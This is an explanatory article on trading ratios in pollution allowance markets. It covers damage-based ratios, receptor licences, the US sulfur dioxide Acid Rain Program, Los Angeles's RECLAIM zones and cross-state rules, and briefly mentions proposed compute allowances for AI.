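# Trading ratios: exchanging allowances whose effects differ by place or use

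## Why one-to-one exchange goes wrong, and what a trading ratio does

An allowance is a transferable right to do a fixed amount of some limited activity, such as emitting one ton of a gas or building one square metre of floor. A government decides how many allowances to issue for a period (the cap), gives them away or auctions them, and lets holders buy and sell them. At the end of the period, each holder surrenders enough allowances to cover its activity. Economists call this cap and trade. Depending on the scheme, allowances may be called permits, licences, credits or quotas.

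Tietenberg, in *The Evolution of Emissions Trading*, traces emissions trading to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that explicit, transferable property rights would move to their best use. Tom Crocker applied this idea to air pollution in 1966, and John Dales applied it to water pollution in 1968. Most later schemes used one-to-one trading, in which an allowance covers the same quantity regardless of who holds it or where they are.

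One-to-one exchange works badly when a unit does more harm in one place than in another. A ton of sulfur dioxide from a chimney beside a large city reaches far more people than a ton from a chimney in empty country, yet under one-to-one trading the remote plant can sell its allowance to the city plant, which can then emit the ton instead. A trading ratio is the number of units the seller must give up for each unit the buyer gains. Regulators usually calculate ratios from weights. A weight is the number of allowances a holder must surrender for one unit of the activity in a given place, and the trading ratio is the buyer's weight divided by the seller's. If a city ton requires five allowances and a country ton requires one, the ratio is five, so country plants must give up five tons for a city plant to emit one more.

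Differences in use cause the same problem as differences in place. The problem would arise with allowances for compute, the computation that AI developers use to train models (build or change them) and for inference (running finished models). Engineers usually measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Tradable compute allowances exist only as proposals. Economists developed the theory for pollution and have worked on it for half a century.

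### How trade spreads the work of cutting

A holder's marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more unit. Suppose one plant would have to spend $100 to cut its next ton and another $50. At any allowance price between the two, both owners gain if the second plant cuts the extra ton and sells the allowance to the first. Tietenberg (2003) describes the result as a flow of allowances towards their highest-valued use. The flow stops when the holders' marginal abatement costs are equal.

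Muller and Mendelsohn (2007), in *Efficient Pollution Regulations*, write this out as a small optimisation problem. Each firm picks its emissions so as to minimise the sum of its abatement cost and its spending on allowances at the market price P. It therefore keeps cutting until the next cut would cost as much as an allowance:

marginal abatement cost = P

Every firm faces the same allowance price, P, so marginal abatement cost ends up the same at every firm, and no other division of the cuts could reach the same total at lower cost. Most of the method's appeal is that the regulator can achieve this without knowing any firm's costs, just by counting emissions and allowances.

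The proof is about the cost of reaching a given number of tons, but people care about tons because of the harm they do. When some tons do more harm than others, the same number of tons can do different amounts of harm.

### The rule for unequal harm

The marginal damage in a given place, written d, is the harm done by one more unit there. Plants 1 and 2 have marginal damages d₁ and d₂. The aim is now to hold total damage at a fixed level for the least total cost.

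Consider what a dollar of avoided damage costs at each plant. Cutting one unit at plant 1 costs MAC₁ (its marginal abatement cost) and avoids d₁ dollars of damage, so each dollar avoided costs MAC₁/d₁. At plant 2 the figure is MAC₂/d₂. If the first is lower than the second, plant 1 can cut a little more and plant 2 a little less, with total damage unchanged and total cost down. Savings of this kind run out only when

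MAC₁ / d₁ = MAC₂ / d₂

and with many plants the quotient has to be the same at all of them. A plant whose emissions do five times the harm should keep cutting until its last unit costs five times as much.

It remains to find weights that lead firms there. Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, let each source i surrender rᵢ allowances per unit emitted. One more unit of emissions then costs the source rᵢ times the allowance price p, and the source cuts until

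MACᵢ = p × rᵢ

Together with the condition above, this means that the quotient MAC/d is equal everywhere exactly when the weights are proportional to marginal damage. Only the proportions matter, since doubling both the cap and every weight changes nothing. The trading ratio between two sources is then the ratio of their marginal damages, which makes it a damage-based ratio.

Muller and Mendelsohn explain why such ratios appeal to a regulator. Firms are in effect trading harm rather than tons. If the buyer's extra units times the buyer's marginal damage equal the seller's forgone units times the seller's marginal damage, no trade between any two firms can change total damage.

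The derivation treats d as a constant, but the harm from one more ton may depend on how many tons are already in the air. Fixed ratios still work in what Holland and Yates call the regular case, where total damage depends only on a weighted sum of everyone's emissions, because the marginal damages then rise and fall in proportion. If emissions from different places interact in more complicated ways, the right ratio changes as the firms trade. And when the regulator must design the scheme without knowing abatement costs, damage-based ratios are not in general the best available. A later section discusses this result along with the evidence on nitrogen oxides.

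Under a trading ratio, marginal abatement costs per ton also differ between firms. That would normally indicate waste, but here it is deliberate, because equalising the cost per ton is the wrong target when some tons have larger effects than others.

### Two plants, worked through

A city plant and a rural plant each emit 100 units. Each unit does $50 of damage in the city and $10 in the country. Cutting q units costs q² dollars in the city and q²/2 dollars in the country, so the marginal abatement cost is 2q in the city and q in the country. The same cut therefore costs twice as much in the city, but it prevents five times the damage.

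If each plant must cut 50 units and may not trade, the city plant spends $2,500 and the rural plant $1,250, for a total of $3,750. The 50 units each plant still emits do $2,500 of damage in the city and $500 in the country, for a total of $3,000.

If each plant receives 50 allowances and can trade them one-to-one, the city plant buys, because its next cut would cost $100 and the rural plant's would cost $50. Trade continues until 2 × (city cut) = (rural cut), with the two cuts still adding up to 100. The city plant then cuts 33.3 units and the rural plant 66.7, at an allowance price of $66.67. Abatement cost falls by $417 to $3,333. But 16.7 units of emissions have moved from a place where each does $10 of damage to a place where each does $50, so damage rises by $667 to $3,667. The added damage exceeds the saving by $250, so the trade leaves society worse off even though both owners gain.

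For the third arrangement, set the city's weight at five and the rural plant's at one. Permitting the original 50 units each takes 250 allowances for the city and 50 for the country, a cap of 300. Least cost requires 2 × (city cut)/50 = (rural cut)/10, so the rural cut is 0.4 times the city cut. Holding damage at $3,000 means avoiding $3,000 of the uncontrolled $6,000:

50 × (city cut) + 10 × 0.4 × (city cut) = 3,000

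The city cuts 55.6 units and the rural plant 22.2. The cost is $3,086 plus $247, which is again $3,333. (That the figure matches the one-to-one case is an accident of the numbers.)

| Arrangement | City cut | Rural cut | Total emissions | Abatement cost | Damage | Cost plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 each, no trade | 50 | 50 | 100 | $3,750 | $3,000 | $6,750 |
| One-to-one trade | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 | $3,333 | $3,667 | $7,000 |
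| 5:1 ratio | 55.6 | 22.2 | 122.2 | $3,333 | $3,000 | $6,333 |
| One-to-one, cap cut until damage is $3,000 | 42.9 | 85.7 | 71.4 | $5,510 | $3,000 | $8,510 |

The ratio reverses the direction of trade. The city plant, which would buy allowances under one-to-one exchange, sells them instead. It cuts its emissions by another 5.6 units, which frees 27.8 allowances, and the rural plant uses these to emit 27.8 units more. Total emissions therefore rise by 22 per cent while damage stays the same, so the scheme will look like a failure to anyone who judges it by tonnage.

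A regulator worried about damage could keep one-to-one trading and tighten the cap, as in the last row of the table. This would cost $5,510, well above the cost with no trade at all, because the rural plant would have to make very large cuts that do little good.

Under one-to-one trading, the regulator also loses control of total damage. Rabotyagov and Feng (2010), in *Does permit trading minimize cost under an average pollution target?*, show in a two-firm model that the gap between allowances issued and pollution caused equals the second firm's emissions times the difference between the trading ratio and the true relative harm, so the gap is zero when the ratio is correct. In the example, with a ratio of one where the true figure is five, 100 allowances cover the equivalent of 100 rural units plus four times the city plant's emissions. To know that quantity in advance, the regulator would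 have to know the plants' costs, and the attraction of a market was that the regulator would not need to know them.

The target in this example is severe. If neither plant cut anything, abatement would cost nothing and damage would be $6,000, which is less than the total of cost and damage in any row of the table. That total is lowest, at $5,325, when the city plant cuts 25 units and the rural plant cuts 10, because marginal abatement cost then equals marginal damage in each place. The same 5:1 ratio produces this outcome if the cap is 465 instead of 300. The ratio and the cap are separate decisions, and a correct ratio does not make up for a badly chosen cap. Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) estimate in *Efficient Pollution Regulation* that the savings from damage-based ratios in the American sulfur dioxide market are $310 million to $940 million a year.

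### Licences to emit and licences to pollute a place

In the two-plant example, each plant harms different people, and the harm has a known dollar value. Real emissions drift over many places, and the law often limits concentrations instead of putting a value on damage. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, supplied the theory for that case. He began with Kenneth Arrow's result that markets could in principle deal with harms to third parties if there were a separate commodity for each combination of harm, producer and sufferer. However, each such market would have only one buyer and one seller, so nothing would push them towards a competitive price.

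Montgomery's way out was to define rights by place. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, give a clear account of his two systems. Take a set of receptors, the points where the air must meet a standard. A transfer coefficient states how much one unit of emissions from a given source adds to the concentration at a given receptor. (The literature on rivers speaks of delivery coefficients, the share of a unit released upstream that arrives at the point of measurement.)

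Under the first system, the regulator issues "pollution licences". Each licence allows its holder to raise the concentration at one named receptor by one unit. If a firm emits 10 tons, and each ton adds 0.3 units at one receptor and 0.1 at another, the firm needs three licences for the first receptor and one for the second. Montgomery proved that competitive trading in these licences meets every standard at the least total cost, no matter who receives the licences at the start. Again, the regulator does not need to know anything about abatement costs.

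His second system uses "emission licences", or rights to emit. They do not trade one-to-one, although Krupnick and colleagues point out that even a specialist had thought they did. A sale is allowed only if it does not raise the concentration at any receptor. This is simpler for firms, but whether trading reaches the least-cost outcome now depends on the initial allocation. If that allocation leaves the air at some receptor cleaner than the standard demands, later trades cannot use up the difference, even where doing so would save a great deal of money. Avoiding this requires an initial allocation that puts every receptor exactly at its limit, which is usually impossible with two sources and three or more receptors.

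So the system with the stronger theoretical result needs a separate market for every receptor. Each firm must assemble a portfolio of licences and may have to buy in one market while selling in another. Two firms can need a separate transaction for every receptor they both affect. If pollution tends to collect in local hot spots, the receptors have to be close together, which increases the number of markets. Dividing the region into zones, with one-to-one trading within each zone and none between them, means firms no longer need a portfolio, but it leaves few buyers and sellers in each zone, so prices become uncertain and competition weak.

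In *The Empirical Properties of Two Classes of Designs*, Atkinson and Tietenberg (1982) tested the alternatives in a model of St. Louis with the 27 largest sources of particulates and nine receptors. Licences by receptor were the cheapest way to meet any given standard, as the theory predicts, but their prices were too erratic for any firm to plan an investment around. As the standard tightened in steps from 20 micrograms per cubic metre to 1, the price at one receptor went from zero to 100, back to zero, up to 653, then to 2,606 and back to zero. This happened because cuts made to meet the standard at one receptor also clean the air at others, and the receptor where the standard is hardest to meet changes as the standard changes.

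They also tested a simpler design, a single market that weighted each source only by its effect on the worst receptor. This is effectively a trading-ratio scheme, and it cost nearly as little as the full set of markets because only a few receptors ever had a positive price. It was less exact. When the modelled regulator aimed for 4 micrograms, the worst reading was 5.22.

Total emissions rise in the city-scale St. Louis model, as they do in the two-plant example. At lenient standards, the systems that took location into account let sources emit at least twice as many tons as the systems that ignored it, while meeting the same limits. Atkinson and Tietenberg thought this harmless for particulates, which mostly fall nearby, but potentially serious for sulfur oxides, which travel hundreds of miles past the last receptor. Their concern applies to trading ratios in general, because a ratio keeps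 constant only the damage included in its calculation.

Krupnick and colleagues proposed a compromise they called pollution offsets, in which firms trade rights to emit and the agency runs each proposed trade through an air-quality model, approving it if no standard is broken anywhere. Muller and Mendelsohn object that this keeps the complexity of the receptor markets, and prefer fixed exchange rates. Their method adds one ton of emissions at one source in a computer model, recalculates damage across the whole country, and takes the difference as that source's marginal damage. This combines the effects at all receptors into one number per source, but that number guarantees nothing about any particular place. The numbers can differ widely between sources. According to an article for the Cato Institute, it would take a cut of 50 tons of sulfur dioxide in Klamath County, Oregon, to offset one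 ton in Hudson County, New Jersey, just upwind of New York City.

### When one-to-one trading is right

If a unit of emissions does the same harm wherever it comes from, every damage-based ratio equals one and the elaborate systems reduce to a single market. Krupnick and colleagues offer chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that thin the ozone layer, as a nearly perfect case. Carbon dioxide is another as far as location goes. Tietenberg adds the case in which the law sets its target as total emissions, though the legislature has then simply assumed that differences in harm don't matter.

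One-to-one trading can also be right when harm does differ, if the difference is too small to justify the trouble of using a ratio. Krupnick and colleagues cite a study of the Willamette River in Oregon, where letting all polluters trade one-for-one raised abatement costs only very slightly above the minimum. The same happens in the two-plant example if the city's damage is $12 a unit instead of $50 and the country's stays at $10. With total damage held at the level that equal cuts of 50 would produce, one-to-one trading costs $3,545 and the correct ratio of 1.2 costs $3,517. The ratio saves less than one per cent, compared with 40 per cent when the gap was fivefold.

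A regulator has to weigh savings of that size against the cost of estimating and defending the ratios. Holland and Yates note that the European carbon market has over 12,000 sources, far too many for individual ratios, and suggest grouping them; they managed about 50 ratios in their own example. They also warn that once sources can have different ratios, each has a reason to lobby for a better one. A uniform rule leaves less to lobby for, and I suspect this political advantage has mattered more than any calculation of transaction costs.

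### What a fair rate could mean

People who ask for a fair exchange rate may want quite different things, and the two plants show how far the answers diverge.

They may mean an equal outcome, in which the trade leaves total harm unchanged. This requires the damage-based ratio, which here is five rural units for one city unit.

They may mean equal value to the holders, so that each side gives up as much value as it receives. At the starting point of 50 cuts each, the right to emit one more unit is worth $100 to the city plant and $50 to the rural plant, which gives a rate of two to one. If the regulator imposed that rate, neither owner would have a reason to trade. Equal value is what fairness means in ordinary commerce, but it leaves out effects on third parties.

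Or they may mean an equal burden on those affected, with no group of bystanders made worse off to benefit another. The 5:1 ratio fails this test because, although total damage stays at $3,000, damage to city residents falls from $2,500 to $2,222 while damage to rural residents rises from $500 to $778, an increase of more than half. No other ratio would help, because when two plants harm separate groups, any trade adds to the harm around the buyer. Only a limit on trade or compensation for the losers can meet this demand. Montgomery's condition that no receptor may get worse is a strict version of it and would forbid every trade between these two plants.

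Ruhl and Salzman, in *Currencies and the Commodification of Environmental Law*, argue that most of what newer environmental markets exchange, such as wetlands and the habitats of endangered species, differs in type and time as well as place. A trading ratio can then be fair in one of these respects and unfair in another, and a single ratio becomes harder to trust as the number of differences grows.

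### The options open to a regulator

Regulators who reject plain one-to-one trading have six main alternatives, which they can combine:

- Damage-based ratios set each trading ratio equal to the ratio of marginal damages.
- Safety margin ratios make buyers obtain extra units because the effect of the units sold is uncertain.
- Price-based ratios exchange units according to what they are worth in the market.
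- Zone limits forbid or restrict trades into places where more of the activity would do most harm.
- Separate caps give each place or use its own allowances, with no exchange between them.
- Differentiated taxes drop allowances and charge each source per unit according to its marginal damage.

The earliest American scheme combined a zone limit with a trading ratio. From 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency let new factories into regions that had missed their air-quality deadlines, provided they bought reductions from existing plants in the same region. Tietenberg recounts that each newcomer had to buy reductions equal to 120 per cent of what it would emit, and the agency retired the extra 20 per cent. This ratio of 1.2 to one was meant to make the air cleaner with each new arrival, not to adjust for differences in harm between plants.

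## Air pollution markets in the United States: one-to-one trading and zone limits

The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, had neither the regional boundary nor the extra 20 per cent. One allowance covered one ton of sulfur dioxide from a power plant anywhere in the country. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018) found in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits* that by 2002 allowances had moved from generating units in the West to units in the East whose smoke reached more people. Economists and officials still treat the program as the model of a successful pollution market, which makes it a good case for studying the drawbacks of one-to-one trading.

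### Why Congress accepted a ton for a ton

The program aimed to cut power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions to half their 1980 level. Its first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting generating units. Each received allowances for 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel it had burned in 1985–87. From 2000 the program covered every unit above 25 megawatts, including about 1,100 that burned coal, and the rate fell to 1.2 pounds. Chan and colleagues explain that owners could trade allowances within and across states and save them for later, but could not borrow from future years.

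A plant's owner could comply by buying allowances, switching to low-sulfur coal, or fitting a scrubber, which removed about 85 per cent of the sulfur dioxide. Most low-sulfur coal came from western states such as Wyoming and Utah, so western plants could switch cheaply. For many eastern plants, buying allowances was cheaper than paying to ship the coal by rail.

Congress wanted to protect soils, forests and lakes from acid rain. Research showed only later how much people's health benefits from cutting sulfur dioxide, which turns into fine particles in the air. Acid rain does more harm in some places than in others, but lawmakers could expect halving national emissions to help the damaged lakes wherever trading moved the emissions.

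While the market operated, states still had to meet national air-quality standards, and some set limits for individual plants that were tighter than 1.2 pounds. Holding allowances did not exempt a plant from these rules. In their article for the Cato Institute, Muller and Mendelsohn point out that regulators historically had no estimates of the damage from each source, so they could not have calculated trading ratios.

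The choice looked sound at first because plants in the first phase cut their emissions far below what the law allowed, according to the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group. Later markets copied the design. *Designing markets for pollution when damages vary across sources* (Fowlie and Muller, 2010) describes existing and planned programs as almost exclusively "emissions-based", its term for one-to-one trading.

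### The harm from one ton

Muller and Mendelsohn supplied the missing estimates. They used a computer model to add one ton of a pollutant at a single source and recalculate national damage, repeating this for each combination of about 10,000 sources and six pollutants, for a total of 60,000 runs. In each run they traced the extra ton through the air to every county, worked out how many people would breathe it, applied published estimates of the resulting illness and death, and put a dollar value on the harm. Premature deaths account for most of the total. They modelled power plants and large factories individually, accounting for chimney height, and grouped cars, houses and small businesses by county.

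According to the Cato Institute article, the median source does $970 of damage per ton of sulfur dioxide and $1,170 per ton of fine particles. Damage per ton at the extremes differs by a factor of about 50 for sulfur dioxide, as it does between Hudson and Klamath counties, and by a factor of about 170 for fine particles.

A ton of pollution can do much more damage from one source than from another nearby. In the 2007 draft of their paper, Muller and Mendelsohn estimated the damage from a ton of fine particles released at ground level at $23,000 in Chicago and $5,200 in Kankakee County, Illinois, 35 miles away. The height of release also affects the damage. A ton of sulfur dioxide released at street level in New York City does as much harm as eight tons from a power station in the same city with a 495-foot chimney, because the tall chimney spreads the gas over a wider area with fewer people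 in it.

A proposal to write such numbers into law would probably start an argument about the value of a life. For their conservative figures, Muller and Mendelsohn valued a one-in-10,000 chance of death at $200 a year, or $2 million per life, with lower values for older people. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used $600, or $6 million per life, at every age. Using the EPA's values raises Muller and Mendelsohn's estimate of the average damage per ton of sulfur dioxide at the power plants they studied from $900 to $3,900.

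The ratios barely change, however. Under either set of assumptions, a source of fine particles at the 99th percentile of damage does 132 times as much harm per ton as one at the 1st percentile, because a higher value of life raises damages everywhere by about the same proportion. Muller and Mendelsohn also found that the marginal damage of sulfur dioxide at a given site stayed practically constant from the first ton to the ten-thousandth. A regulator can therefore set the ratios for sulfur dioxide without settling what a life is worth, and need not revise them every time a plant changes its output. But the right cap depends heavily on the value of life.

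### A better cap was worth more than better ratios

Muller and Mendelsohn (2009) estimate that damage-based ratios would save $310 million to $940 million a year. That is large compared with the roughly $150 million a year that the program saved by allowing trade at all, according to one estimate they cite. They also report that setting total emissions correctly and including more sources could save many times more than the ratios. A correction they published in 2012 updated the mortality rates behind their estimates, so the range is best read as an order of magnitude.

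The 2007 draft shows how much the level of the cap matters. It covers 660 generating units that produced more than 80 per cent of the sulfur dioxide in the program. In 2002 they emitted 7.75 million tons, and an allowance cost $175. Owners could therefore avoid one more ton for about $175, while each ton emitted did an average of $900 of damage. A slightly lower cap would have avoided about five dollars of harm for each dollar spent.

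To find out how far the cuts should go, Muller and Mendelsohn assumed that a plant's marginal abatement cost rises as its emissions E fall, according to

marginal abatement cost = a × E^(−b)

They chose a for each plant so that the marginal cost of cutting emissions was $175 at its 2002 emissions, and tried three values of b. Raising the allowance price to $900 multiplies emissions by (175/900)^(1/b). When b is 2.9, the value of the three that makes the cost of further cuts rise fastest, total emissions fall from 7.75 million to 4.41 million tons.

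| Value of b | Best total emissions under one-to-one trading (million tons) | Yearly gain from that cap | Further yearly gain from damage-based ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 4.41 | $1.83 billion | $0.10 billion |
| 1.7 | 2.87 | $2.75 billion | $0.10 billion |
| 1.2 | 2.04 | $3.29 billion | $0.10 billion |

The draft estimates the gain from ratios at $100 million, well below the published range, but both versions find a much larger gain from a better cap. Muller and Mendelsohn attribute the small gain from ratios to steep cost curves, because plants facing different weights do not change their emissions much. Marginal damages also vary less among power plants than among all sources. On the draft's map, they range from about $140 to about $2,520 a ton for power plants, a spread of 18 to one. At a price of $175, nearly all the plants, urban or rural, should have been cutting more, and ratios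 would not correct that.

The sizes of these gains are somewhat doubtful because they come from extrapolating a cost curve from a single observed price to cuts of between 43 and 74 per cent. The conclusion that there are gains is much safer, because the average damage was far above $175 even with the conservative value of life.

The EPA independently reached a similar view. In December 2003 it drafted the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR), which aimed to cut sulfur dioxide in the eastern states to 57 per cent below the Acid Rain Program's level. Chan and colleagues note that allowance prices began to rise sharply the next month. The agency's main response to the health evidence was thus a lower cap in the half of the country where the harm was greatest.

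### What the trades did to health

Ratios would have had little value if one-to-one trading had barely moved pollution. *The social cost of trading* (Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn, 2011) estimated the effect of trading from 2000 to 2007 by comparing damage under the program with damage under two alternatives. In one, every plant emits according to the allowances it originally received. In the other, every plant meets a uniform performance standard, a single limit on emissions per unit of fuel. Trading increased damage in both comparisons.

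Chan and colleagues made the same two comparisons for 2002, with a newer version of the damage model and their own estimate of costs. They used owners' decisions that year to model the choice of coal and scrubber at 761 older coal-fired units, then simulated the choices those owners would have made under a uniform standard.

| Study | Alternative to trading | Effect of trading on yearly health damage | Effect of trading on yearly cost |
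|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues, conservative value of life | Original allocation | up $0.8–1.1 billion | |
| Henry and colleagues, conservative value of life | Uniform standard | up $1.5–1.9 billion | |
| Henry and colleagues, EPA value of life | Original allocation | up $2.4–3.2 billion | |
| Henry and colleagues, EPA value of life | Uniform standard | up $4.4–5.4 billion | |
| Chan and colleagues, all units | Original allocation | up $2.1 billion | |
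| Chan and colleagues, 761 older units | Uniform standard | down $0.17 billion | down $0.2 billion |

The two teams roughly agree about the original allocation. Chan and colleagues valued a life at $6 million, so their $2.1 billion is best compared with the $2.4 billion to $3.2 billion that Henry and colleagues found using the EPA's values. Total emissions were held at 10.2 million tons with and without trading, so the 1.8 per cent increase in damage came entirely from the change in where the tons were emitted. In the working-paper version of their study, Chan and colleagues varied the assumptions and found that trading increased damage every time. The increase fell to $840 million when they valued a life at $2 million, and rose to almost $4 billion when they used a stronger link between particles and deaths.

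The two studies disagree about the uniform standard, and much of Chan and colleagues' result comes from how they designed theirs. They set it so that the 761 units would emit the same total as they did in 2002, about 7 million tons. But those units had received allowances for only 5 million tons that year, and they covered two-thirds of the difference with allowances they bought. The simulated standard therefore already includes most of the pollution that trading brought to these plants. It only rearranges that pollution among them, and since most have large populations downwind, total damage hardly changes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. The comparison with the original allocation is the better measure of how trading affected health.

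Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion of added damage and concluding that the market failed, because the saving covers 761 units and the damage covers every unit in the program. They also regard $200 million as a lower bound. Without trade, the older plants would have had to avoid emitting well over a million more tons, at a cost the study did not estimate. Forecasts made before the second phase had put its savings much higher, at $784 million to $1.92 billion a year.

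Henry and colleagues, who cite savings of $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion, conclude that it is "not clear" whether the program was more efficient than comparable direct regulation. That seems about right, since the studies make a good case that the trades harmed health but do not show that the country would have done better without trade. The harm from the trades was also small compared with the $91 billion of damage done in 2002 by the emissions that remained at the 761 units, so even perfect ratios would have addressed only a small part of the problem.

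### Why the trades went towards people

The effect of trading on damage depends on which plants buy allowances. If dᵢ is the marginal damage at plant i and ΔEᵢ is the change in its emissions, the change in total damage is the sum of dᵢ × ΔEᵢ over all plants. When total emissions stay fixed, trading increases damage if the plants that raise their emissions tend to have above-average marginal damage, and reduces it if they tend to have below-average marginal damage.

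In the sulfur dioxide market, the buyers were mostly eastern plants far from low-sulfur coal, and the East is also more populated. Plants with higher costs of cutting emissions therefore tended to cause more damage per ton, like the city plant in the two-plant example. According to Chan and colleagues, if the correlation had run the other way, the same one-to-one rule would have reduced damage as well as cost. A regulator can therefore tell whether one-to-one trading is likely to increase damage by knowing only the sign of this correlation.

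In *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, Deschenes and Weber (2025) found that the correlation was weak, close to zero, in the NOx Budget Program, a later market for nitrogen oxides in the eastern states.

The national increase in damage of 1.8 per cent was very uneven across counties. Chan and colleagues found that damage fell in most counties west of a line from western Indiana to the Gulf coast and rose in most counties east of it, though it fell in the coastal counties north of New York City. Damage rose by 5 to 10 per cent in central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland, and by more than 10 per cent in a few counties in West Virginia. Fewer than ten counties, in and near Pittsburgh, Washington and Baltimore, each bore over $50 million of extra damage, while the great majority bore less than $5 million.

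Damage-based ratios would have discouraged these particular trades, but they would not have guaranteed anything to Baltimore.

### When an extra ton makes city air cleaner

Ratios are also difficult to apply to nitrogen oxides. In a 2012 comment, Art Fraas and Randall Lutter pointed to neglected results in the published paper, in which nitrogen oxides have negative marginal damage in many urban counties. By those estimates, an extra ton emitted there does more good than harm. This can happen because nitrogen oxides affect ozone, a harmful gas, in two ways. They form it by reacting with other pollutants in sunlight, but freshly emitted nitric oxide also destroys it, and the destruction can outweigh the formation where the air already holds a lot of nitrogen oxides.

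A damage-based trading ratio doesn't work properly when an extra ton of emissions does negative damage in one of the two places. Suppose one more ton does $50 of damage in a small town and minus $100 in a city, and the town plant wants to buy from the city plant. The ratio is then −0.5, so for the town plant to emit one more ton, the city plant must emit half a ton more instead of cutting its emissions. Both plants pollute more, yet the calculated total damage is unchanged because $50 of harm in the town cancels $50 of benefit in the city. Fraas and Lutter warned of trades like this, in which both buyer and seller increase their emissions. Because the city plant's emissions have a negative weight, its owner would also earn allowances by polluting.

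The calculation holds only for small changes. A small cut in a city's nitrogen oxide emissions may raise ozone, but a large cut will eventually lower it, because ozone cannot form without nitrogen oxides. Economists call such a relationship nonconvex. A market based on today's marginal damages would discourage the large cut that would benefit the city. A regulator could set negative weights to zero or exclude the cities that have them, but either choice gives up the simple rule that made damage-based ratios attractive.

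Fraas and Lutter also objected that Muller and Mendelsohn had assumed regulators know damages with certainty, and argued that uncertain estimates for individual plants would invite lobbying and costly lawsuits. Muller and Mendelsohn replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*. They called both points important and discussed how to design policy for sources with negative damages and how statistical uncertainty affects the ratios.

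*Linking Policy to Statistical Uncertainty in Air Pollution Damages* (2011) recalculates the damages from 565 generating units many times, randomly varying the assumptions. Uncertainty about death rates and the value of life greatly affects the damage per ton, but for every pollutant except nitrogen oxides, only uncertainty in the air-quality modelling affects the ratios. A plant owner challenging a sulfur dioxide ratio in court would therefore have to dispute the modelling of wind and chemistry, while one challenging a nitrogen oxides ratio could dispute other assumptions as well.

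### One-way trade in Southern California

A zone limit requires much less modelling. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) opened in 1994 for nitrogen oxides and sulfur oxides from factories, refineries and power plants around Los Angeles. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, the regional air regulator, divided its territory into a coastal zone and an inland zone, and allowances traded one-to-one within each zone.

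A coastal plant that wanted to emit more than its starting allocation could buy only allowances that originated on the coast, while an inland plant could buy from either zone. The district based this rule on the wind, which usually blows in from the ocean. Coastal emissions drift over the basin and form smog further inland, while inland emissions rarely affect the coast. Moving a ton of emissions from inland to the coast would therefore expose more people along the way, but moving it from the coast inland would not.

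The district in effect set a trading ratio of one for sales from the coast to inland plants and an infinite ratio for sales in the other direction. To do this, it only had to know whether a ton emitted on the coast or inland did more harm. Inland plants can use coastal allowances, so coastal allowances should never sell for less than inland ones, though they can sell for much more.

The evidence on who breathed cleaner air is mixed in the two studies of the whole market that Deschenes and Weber summarise. Meredith Fowlie and colleagues compared plants in RECLAIM with similar plants outside it and found no sign that the market worked against equity. They looked at the people living near each plant but did not model where the wind carried the pollution. Corbett Grainger and Thanicha Ruangmas used the same comparison and also modelled how the pollution dispersed. They found that pollution fell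 more in higher-income areas, and that Black communities gained relative to White ones while Hispanic communities lost.

The study that includes the wind should carry more weight, because the basin was divided into zones only because its wind blows one way. Neither study isolates the effect of the zone rule, so they do not show whether exposure would have been worse without it. The rule also could not determine who gained within a zone, where a refinery beside a poor neighbourhood could still buy allowances from a plant in an empty industrial district.

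In 2017 the district's board decided to wind down trading in nitrogen oxides and return to direct limits on each kind of equipment. A California law passed the same year, AB 617, supported this shift by requiring many large industrial plants to install the best available retrofit controls by the end of 2023. The change has been slow, partly because the EPA must approve the replacement rules before plants can leave the market, which was still operating in early 2025.

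### The ruling against region-wide trading

A court limited trading in the eastern states. CAIR would have let power plants trade across the whole region, under caps shared by all its states. It also set a crude trading ratio for sulfur dioxide. Plants in the region would have had to surrender two Acid Rain allowances per ton from 2010 and 2.86 from 2015, while plants elsewhere still surrendered one.

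North Carolina sued, partly because its upwind neighbours could buy allowances instead of cutting their emissions. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prohibit emissions "within the State" that contribute significantly to another state's failure to meet air-quality standards. In *North Carolina v. EPA*, decided in July 2008, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a regional cap did not satisfy this requirement. The judges observed that plants in Alabama could in theory buy enough allowances to cover all their existing emissions, leaving Alabama's contribution to air pollution in Davidson County, North Carolina, unchanged. They also held that the EPA could not use this part of the Act to reduce the value of Acid Rain allowances.

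The objection is that the statute protects particular states, which has little to do with total damage. Even if every trade under CAIR had left total harm across the East unchanged, Alabama would still have owed North Carolina a reduction. Perfect damage-based ratios would have failed the same test.

The court at first struck down CAIR entirely. Chan and colleagues recount that in December 2008 it let the rule stand until the agency could replace it. Deschenes and Weber describe the uncertainty that followed and the dramatic fall in allowance prices, after which CAIR gave plants little incentive to cut emissions.

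### Assurance levels and extra surrender

The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule of 2011, kept interstate trading but limited each state's emissions. The EPA sets this limit, called the assurance level, by calculating a yearly emissions budget for the state and adding a margin for ordinary variation in weather and demand, originally 18 per cent for the annual markets. Plants may buy allowances from other states, one-to-one, as long as their state's total emissions stay below the assurance level.

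If a state's total emissions exceed its assurance level, the owners who exceeded their share of that level must surrender two allowances for each ton of the excess, in addition to the one required for every ton emitted. For example, if plants in a state with a budget of 100,000 tons and an assurance level of 118,000 tons emit 121,000 tons, the excess is 3,000 tons. The owners must then surrender 6,000 extra allowances, and the agency divides that obligation among them.

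The assurance level works like a trading ratio that changes partway through the year. Each ton below the level requires one allowance, and each ton above it requires three from the owners who caused the excess. Exceeding the level can still be cheaper than cutting emissions. If allowances cost $500 and cutting another ton would cost an owner $2,000, the three allowances would cost only $1,500. The rule also divides the states into two groups for sulfur dioxide and bars plants in one group from using the other group's allowances.

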